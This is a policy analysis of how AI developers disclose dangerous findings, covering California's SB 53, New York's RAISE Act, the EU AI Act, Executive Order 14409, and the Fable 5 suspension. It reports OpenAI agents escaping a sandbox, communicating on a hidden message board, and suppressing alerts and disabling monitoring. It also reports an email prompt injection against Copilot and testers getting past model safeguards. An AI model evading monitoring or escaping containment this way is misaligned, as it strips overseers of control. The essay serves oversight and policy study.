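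*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

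Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise, and many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The rule about employees is the most worrying part, because staff are often the people who know that a test was rushed or that a manager ignored a result, and there may be no written record of it. The right to report a refusal is still valuable, because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

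OpenAI's first assessments also focus on whether its models behave as intended during training and internal use, and whether its monitoring works. Both are important after the Hugging Face attack, but a software maintainer or health agency would learn little from these assessments about whether a new model had become much better at hacking or biology. Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, which may cover part of that gap.

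### Researchers nobody invited

Independent researchers also find problems without a company's invitation. In early 2025, a team at Aim Security Labs discovered that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal private data, as Hurel and colleagues describe. Uninvited researchers can examine products from companies that don't invite evaluators, and they have no access agreement to protect. They can't study a closed model before its release, so they are better at finding weak safeguards than at giving early warning.

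The law and companies' terms of use can discourage outside evaluators. Testing a safeguard often means trying to break it, which may violate the terms, and a researcher could lose an account or face a lawsuit. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", in which companies would promise not to ban or sue researchers for good-faith safety research.

Longpre and a larger group added practical proposals in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would report flaws in a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Companies would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw and offer legal protection to the people who submit them. A method of defeating one model's safeguards often works on others, so a shared system would pass each report to everyone it might affect, not just one developer.

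Legal protection for researchers needs limits, because a criminal could also claim to be doing research. Brundage and colleagues would protect only people who follow established good practice, and would avoid leaving victims with no one to hold liable if the research caused harm. Such protection is easier to arrange for testing whether an email assistant leaks data than for biology, where even checking a finding can mean handling dangerous instructions.

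## What must developers report by law?

The largest AI developers must now publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report some kinds of serious incidents. But the main laws in California, New York and the European Union don't require a developer to tell officials promptly that an unreleased model has gained a dangerous capability if the model has harmed nobody. Defenders therefore still depend largely on voluntary warnings to give them time to prepare.

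### The three laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Hochul and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has a safety chapter for the most powerful models. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but must still comply with the Act. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, mainly the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, but not the duties of general-purpose model developers.

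| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same large developers | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Report at release | Public, with summaries of risk assessments and their results | Public, much as in California | Detailed report to the EU's AI Office, and a public summary where needed |
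| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The state, through a new office in its financial regulator | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What stays confidential | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and redacted trade secrets and security details | Redacted trade secrets and security details | Most of the detailed report |
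| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with revenue of $20 billion would risk a penalty of $1 million for each violation in California and about $600 million in the EU. Developers below California's revenue threshold have some of the same duties, including incident reports, but SB 53 sets no fine for ignoring them.

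Computing thresholds exclude some important models. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss. At roughly 10^15 operations a second per chip, that comes to about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, even if the chips ran at full speed throughout. This is less than a tenth of California's threshold and also below the EU's, so a company could release a similar open-weight model today without having to report on it to California.

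### Could federal law override the states?

Congress could override the state laws but has not done so. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to override them through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The next month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. A broad federal AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic had still not passed by mid-November 2026 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

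SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets California accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal standard is at least as strict. Developers currently have no federal duty to file such reports. Trump revoked the 2023 order that required developers to hand over test results, and compliance with his own Executive Order 14409 is voluntary.

### Reporting an incident, publishing results and running a test

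A duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong, so it can help officials contain the damage and warn others but can't prevent the first attack. A duty to publish test results can warn people before any harm occurs, but only about dangers the company has tested for. As the economic models of disclosure suggest, this second duty may discourage companies from testing unless the law also requires it.

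California's SB 53 contains the first two duties and only an indirect version of the third. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it defines thresholds, assesses whether its models reach them and uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify any tests or how much elicitation is enough. The report at release must state how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer that used none seems able to comply by saying so.

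The EU goes further. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Under the Code, elicitation should also match what realistic attackers could achieve, and independent outside evaluators are generally expected to take part. This is close to a duty to run a worst-case test. But the developer still writes most of the tests, and an official who thinks they are too weak would have to argue about what counts as state of the art.

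### A finding that has harmed nobody

Suppose a large developer discovers on March 1 that an unreleased model can help a moderately skilled criminal break into corporate networks. Nobody has misused the model. Staff use it for their own work during the spring, and the developer plans to release it on June 1.

In California, the company wouldn't have to file an incident report in March, because a model's skill at hacking is not in itself a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature defined four kinds of incident. Three require actual harm: deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

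A dangerous capability may not pose a "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines it. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it is enough that the model gives a human expert-level help. But a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight", so a model that helps a human hacker could fall outside the definition, however good its help.

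A developer can choose to cover more risks than the statutory definition includes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both California's law and the EU Code, includes a risk tier for models that substantially help small organisations attack reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI would therefore probably have to assess such a model and summarise the result at release. A rival whose framework covered only the statutory definition might lawfully release a similar model without disclosing this capability.

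Under the EU rules, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold. Officials then know that a powerful model exists, but not what it can do. The AI Office gets the test results in a report due by the time the company puts the model on the European market. Every signatory to the Code must assess the risk that its model could help with large-scale cyberattacks, so this report should describe the finding in some detail.

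| | March 1, the company finds the ability | March to May, staff use the model | June 1, release | If the company shelves the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Possibly a line in a confidential summary | Public summary, if the company's framework covers the danger | No release report |
| New York, from 2027 | No report | Probably no report | Much as in California | No release report |
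| EU | No report of the ability | No report of the ability | Detailed report to the AI Office | Probably no report of the ability |

An official would probably receive the finding on the day of release or shortly before it. Customers get the model at the same time, so defenders would have no guaranteed head start. Some software companies had several weeks with Claude Mythos Preview, but none of these laws would have required Anthropic to give them that time.

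Under SB 53, a limited release can require a developer to report publicly earlier than it would like. The law counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving selected companies a model to search their own software for flaws would seem to count as deployment, so the developer would have to publish a report when those companies got access.

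### Summaries that the public can't see

California is unusual in requiring reports on models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

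This duty is useful because it can cover models that a company never releases, such as GPT-6.1 Astra. But the summary covers "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that does few assessments will have little to report. Under OpenAI's framework, its process applies to internal models only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around oversight, so a hacking ability that would mainly help outsiders might not appear in the summary.

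The agency that receives the summaries normally handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. It may pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but SB 53 doesn't require it to test a model or check a company's conclusions.

From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. This will give the public its first official figures. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of required reports, gives the same due date. The annual report won't cover the summaries of internal risk, and it must leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or endanger security. Even a count of incidents would be new information, although a count of zero could mean that companies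 had failed to recognise or report any.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first prominent case to raise this question. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack, because the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

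However, the part of the definition about deception does not require injury. Its exception covers only evaluations designed to bring out that deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The attack would therefore have been reportable if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk by doing so. The agents may have met the first condition, since they escaped an isolated network and communicated on a hidden message board. It is more doubtful that they met the second, and the company is the first to judge both.

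The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that misses the early signs, as OpenAI did in late May, does not yet have a deadline.

OpenAI told Bloomberg it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities about the attack. The public wouldn't know if it had also filed a report under SB 53, because such reports are confidential. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still thought it was strong but that the work wasn't finished.

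### Employees who report a danger

If a company stays silent, its own staff may be the only people who can reveal what it knows. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate.

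Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send anyone who uses it a monthly update, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. In court, the employee has to show only that reporting probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

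SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would qualify, but an engineer who happened to see an alarming result might not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. It also may not protect a tester who reports a model that helps human hackers, because the same definition of catastrophic risk applies. The tester would be safer if the company had also broken a rule, for example by making a misleading public statement about the model.

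New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports.

These protections may do more to reveal hidden findings than the filing deadlines do, because an employee can report a test that the company never wrote up. But they only work if an employee is willing to risk a well-paid career and an official can understand the report.

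### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about how safely it ran such tests. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

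The suit rests on two older laws. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law lets a court stop activities that endanger the community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking civil penalties.

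OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. No court has yet tested the state's claims, and at least one conflicts with OpenAI's account. The state alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own security alert led it to investigate.

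The suit's two stated grounds don't include SB 53, and the complaint's opening summary doesn't accuse OpenAI of missing a report due under that law. Bonta's office may have thought that no report was due, or may have preferred laws with stronger remedies than a fine of $1 million. The office served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, and the complaint says that OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

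Even so, the investigation produced a figure that no published report had contained. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of the incidents may have been minor, and "lost control" is the state's wording. But if the figure is roughly right, officials learned more about the scale of the problem by demanding answers than the public had from OpenAI's own accounts.

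The suit could also discourage openness. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A company's lawyers might conclude that it should publish less. The state has a legitimate interest in punishing misleading statements, but a court could reduce this side effect by letting prompt and candid reports count toward a lighter penalty.

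### Who still designs the tests?

SB 53 has made some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer now risks a fine if it releases a frontier model without describing its risk assessments, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025. It also can't make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If it redacts a published document, it must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years, during which an investigator could ask for it.

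But developers largely decide what they promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. He called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it (Fortune, 2026). A company can change its plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

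This gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law enforces. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its separate Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond them. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it would probably not face the penalty for violating its legally required framework, though the breach might make some of its public statements misleading.

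The governance framework also leaves much to the developer's judgment. OpenAI says it treats its test scores as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, which is sensible. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and it says it "may" consult outside experts. This is compatible with careful testing, but a company that tested much less carefully could describe its process in nearly the same words.

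Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, after legislators had softened it in response to industry pressure. The EU's rules now come closest to setting a standard for the tests themselves, and their fines are large enough to influence companies. Their effect will depend on whether the AI Office has the staff and technical skill to recognise a weak test, and is willing to challenge the company that ran it.

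## Should governments test the models themselves?

Governments have good reason to test the most capable models themselves, because they could find dangers the developer missed or kept quiet about. The American and British governments can currently do this properly only if the developer gives them access. In June 2026, the US government showed that it could get a model switched off within hours, based on evidence it had described to the developer only verbally.

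### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary three-stage review (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

1. The government measures models' hacking ability with classified benchmarks and sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

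2. A developer with a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order also told the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which companies can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates searches for flaws, confirms them and decides which fixes should go out first. The White House launched it on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE, according to *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that wants the government to publish its rules.

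The 30 days help software makers only if the government shares what it finds. Suppose the government gets a model two months before public release, trusted partners get it one month before, attackers can download a comparable model four months after, and repairs take six months. If the government's testers tell nobody, software makers have five months before attackers get their model, and they finish repairs a month late. If the testers send flaws to GOLD EAGLE from the first day, software makers have six months and finish just in time.

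GOLD EAGLE's legal protections and funding may not be secure enough to rely on. A 2015 law gives legal protection to companies that share information about flaws, but it lapsed for about six weeks in 2025 and was due to expire again on September 30, 2026. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the coming financial year.

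The benchmarks cover only hacking. A model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would fall below the threshold.

The order also bars officials from using its section on AI models to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can decline the review without breaking any rule. But this clause applies only to that section, and officials keep their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

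### Who takes part, and under what rules?

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented it to AI companies on August 4. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but the White House has not published the text or a list of participants.

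According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and xAI's parent, SpaceX, might not have to submit anything.

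Open-weight models are exempt, though *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering including them. Open-weight models most need a test before release, but there are two reasonable arguments for exempting them. Closed models have usually reached a new level of hacking ability first, so reviewing them should provide the earliest warning. An American review also wouldn't reach the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, a policy consultant, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Both arguments would fail if an American company published the weights of a model that was ahead of the closed ones.

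Smaller companies also object to the framework's secrecy. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their argument that secrecy helps the largest laboratories, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A company approaching the threshold for the first time can't easily plan for a review whose terms it has never seen, while three of its largest competitors helped revise those terms.

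On August 7, Protect Democracy filed freedom-of-information requests with four federal bodies for the framework's text, its legal basis, the terms of participation and the names of those taking part, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. One said it would need more than 20 days, two did not respond in time to a request for faster handling, and the fourth asked for the request in another form. Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

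The government has a good argument for keeping the benchmarks secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn which abilities worried American officials most. But that argument doesn't justify hiding the procedure. The framework isn't classified, and the official who confirmed this in August reportedly said only that it "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

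Even a list of which models the government had examined and when, without the results, would make it harder for a company to pretend that a bad result did not exist.

### How government testers get access

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute depend on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were already giving CAISI access voluntarily.

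CAISI's work covers more than the new order's benchmarks. Reuters' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* reports that CAISI focuses on "demonstrable risks", including chemical weapons, biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. But the Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public reporting of the tests. The public may therefore never learn what CAISI found.

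The British institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview and later helped test the safeguards on its successor. It has published many of its results, which makes its work more useful to outsiders. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) raises the possibility that the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, defenders would lose their best source of public confirmation from a government tester.

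Neither institute can compel a developer to allow testing before release, and must wait for the release if the developer declines. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in this voluntary scheme if major developers stay out or the review is too short to find a problem.

In practice, a large American company may not feel free to refuse the review. Ramkumar reports that industry executives said bypassing it would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. By then, they had seen the Commerce Department act against a model that was already on sale.

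### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models |
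| June 12 | The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone |
| June 26 | The department allowed some approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifted the restrictions on both models |
| July 1 | Public access to Fable 5 returned |

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It applied to foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it had to cut off Americans too. Protect Democracy alleges that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

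The department relied on export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of such controls against a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners. They had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws despite its safeguards. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of the flaws.

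Anthropic disputed the report's significance. It tried the same tasks on other models, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. If this is right, switching off Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the models were publicly available, so other researchers could repeat the comparison.

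The company also objected to the standard behind the order. It said that no developer could make safeguards that were impossible to bypass, and that recalling every developer's product over one narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

To get the restrictions lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and another part of that department had suspended the model with the original safeguards in place.

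Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious weaknesses, its intelligence on misuse before publication, and staff and computing power for official tests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was still unclear what had satisfied the department, especially about access by foreigners. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. This sounds much like the preclearance that the June 2 order expressly did not authorise.

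### Can the government act, or will developers say less?

The case shows that the US government can act quickly, even without a law written for AI. The government also got promises of access from Anthropic that no voluntary framework had secured by then. And the administration could influence other companies without a formal order. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on the day the administration partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI said it would limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from officials.

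But the order was a poor fit for the danger. It sorted users by nationality, which is weak evidence of whether somebody intends to attack a network, and it took a defensive tool away from the security teams using it. Officials had also taken part in testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A developer could reasonably conclude that cooperating with government testers doesn't protect it from a reversal three days after release.

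It is harder to judge whether developers will now disclose less. A report from Amazon triggered the order, not a disclosure by Anthropic. Still, Anthropic had drawn attention to its models' hacking ability since April and had said at the launch that people would probably find ways around the safeguards. A more secretive competitor might have attracted less scrutiny for a model with similar weaknesses.

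The most likely effect is on reports about safeguards, which companies already have the least reason to share. A company that finds a way around its own filter now has to consider that officials might treat the finding as grounds for a recall. Companies may also be less welcoming to outside researchers for the same reason.

Later events provide some evidence against the pessimistic view. OpenAI announced in the summer that its Astra model had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, and both companies privately reported their discoveries in cryptography to the government. Anthropic also began inviting researchers to submit ways round Fable 5's safeguards. So the companies continued to disclose some findings, though nobody outside them can tell how many they withheld.

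An agreed scale of severity would make overreaction less likely. Software security has one for ordinary flaws, but developers and governments have none for methods of defeating a model's safeguards. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method on four points:

- how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
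- how easily an attacker could discover it

Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's method would score very low on the first point, because weaker models gave the same help. The scale is sensible, but a regulator shouldn't simply adopt the scores a company gives its own product. A body such as CAISI could score each method itself and explain its reasons.

### What can the government find out on its own?

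In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published the results of tests that did not need developers' cooperation. That spring, its staff had covertly prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning physical attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced feasible plans, each in less than 12 hours.

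The systems' safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but GAO got past them with common techniques. It then used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check whether the plans were realistic.

These tests are valuable because the companies could not choose the questions, limit access or ask for changes to the report. The tests measured what an ordinary user could get from the public product with its safeguards in place. They also support Anthropic's claim that safeguards throughout the industry had weaknesses, since GAO defeated those of four competing companies.

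GAO could learn far less about the underlying models. It had no helpful-only versions and could not retrain any models, so its tests were not worst-case tests. It also could not examine unreleased models.

The tests don't show precisely how much danger the AI systems added, either. GAO says that the information wasn't new, but that the systems assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving time helps an attacker, but measuring that advantage properly would require a comparison with people doing the same work without AI.

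Covert tests are also a poor source of early warning. GAO published its findings on November 18, at least five months after the tests, and companies had released more powerful models in the meantime. GAO could publish faster, but it would still be testing products the public already had.

### Independent assessors, a duty to test, or better defences?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a modest change to the order. It objects that the NSA director both oversees the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Under the proposal, federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, would assess the evidence, and government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would also publish the criteria for becoming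 a trusted partner.

These centres already have secure buildings, cybersecurity experts and working relationships with the agencies. They don't rely on fees from AI developers, which removes the main worry about private auditors. But several depend on the Defense Department for their contracts, so they are more independent of the companies than of the government. This matters because the NSA has its own interests, as its disputed request about cryptography research suggested. The centres would also need to learn how to retrain frontier models, or borrow the developers' tools.

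A stronger remedy is to require testing before release. The Congressional Research Service mentions two federal proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, though its main concern is discrimination. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft, includes security testing of frontier models. The White House has continued to prefer voluntary commitments. In September, six companies signed a four-point commitment on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as a continuation of self-regulation.

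Requiring companies to submit their models to government testers would address the problem of a company that prefers not to look for dangers. It would also avoid part of the problem with laws that tell companies to test themselves, because officials would run the tests and Congress would not have to specify how hard a company must try. The testers would need the weights or supervised access to them, a helpful-only version, and the developer's help with retraining. Anthropic has already promised staff and computing power for this work, so a law could reasonably require the same of its competitors.

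A compulsory test would give only a minimum estimate of what a model can do. A company might treat a clean result as official approval and do less testing of its own. If testing were required only at release, it would also miss models that staff use internally for months beforehand.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute written before the June order, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against "extraordinary" government intervention, meaning measures that act on predicted harm, place the burden on people who did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the case for it must be. The order against Fable 5 had the first two, and it came close to the third by applying an existing power in a new way without published reasons.

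They mainly argue, as Toner does, that restricting models only delays the spread of dangerous abilities. Nuclear controls work partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. To permanently prevent an ability from spreading, a government would have to license releases and eventually restrict research. They would rather put the effort into resilience, for example by testing the computer systems of hospitals and schools and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They also note that the US once put export controls on encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking.

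The essay argues persuasively against permanent restrictions but gives little reason to oppose testing. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves class voluntary evaluations before release as a mild measure that could give defenders more time. Their alternative, resilience, depends on competent everyday government, and they concede that the American government has a poor record of providing it. Hospitals can't rebuild their defences in the few months between a warning and an attack, so resilience needs both steady funding and early information about threats.

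| | Expertise | Secrecy | Political misuse | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review under the order | Strong in hacking, absent in biology | Rules and results both hidden | Easy, because nobody outside can see how officials choose | Up to 30 days |
| Research centres as assessors | Good in security, less certain in retraining models | Assessors see the evidence, but the public may not | Harder, though agencies still decide | Somewhat longer than now |
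| Compulsory testing | Officials would need developers' tools and many more specialists | A law could require published rules and summaries | Depends on how tightly the law limits officials | The same for every company covered |
| Resilience without restrictions | Spread across many industries | Little needed | Slight | None for releases, but years to build |

The likely delay from testing seems bearable. The American limit of 30 days is close to the 20 business days in the EU's code. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so holding each one back for a full month would be a significant burden. Testers could avoid much of this delay by starting on an earlier version while the company finished its safeguards.

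Political misuse is a more serious objection. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of its models. When another department suspended the company's best products in June, some people were bound to suspect retaliation. There is no proof of it, and the administration also pressed OpenAI to limit a release soon afterwards. But Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* argues that officials who work by hidden rules shouldn't expect the public to trust them, and this is right whatever the motive for the suspension was.

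Although the scheme is voluntary, the order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, and a company can't complain that officials broke rules it has never read. A statute could set one threshold for everyone, require written reasons and allow a quick appeal. It could also separate testing from the power to block a release, so the testers would have no stake in defending a ban. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have acted against Fable 5, but it would have had to put its evidence in writing, and CAISI could have checked whether weaker models behaved the same way.
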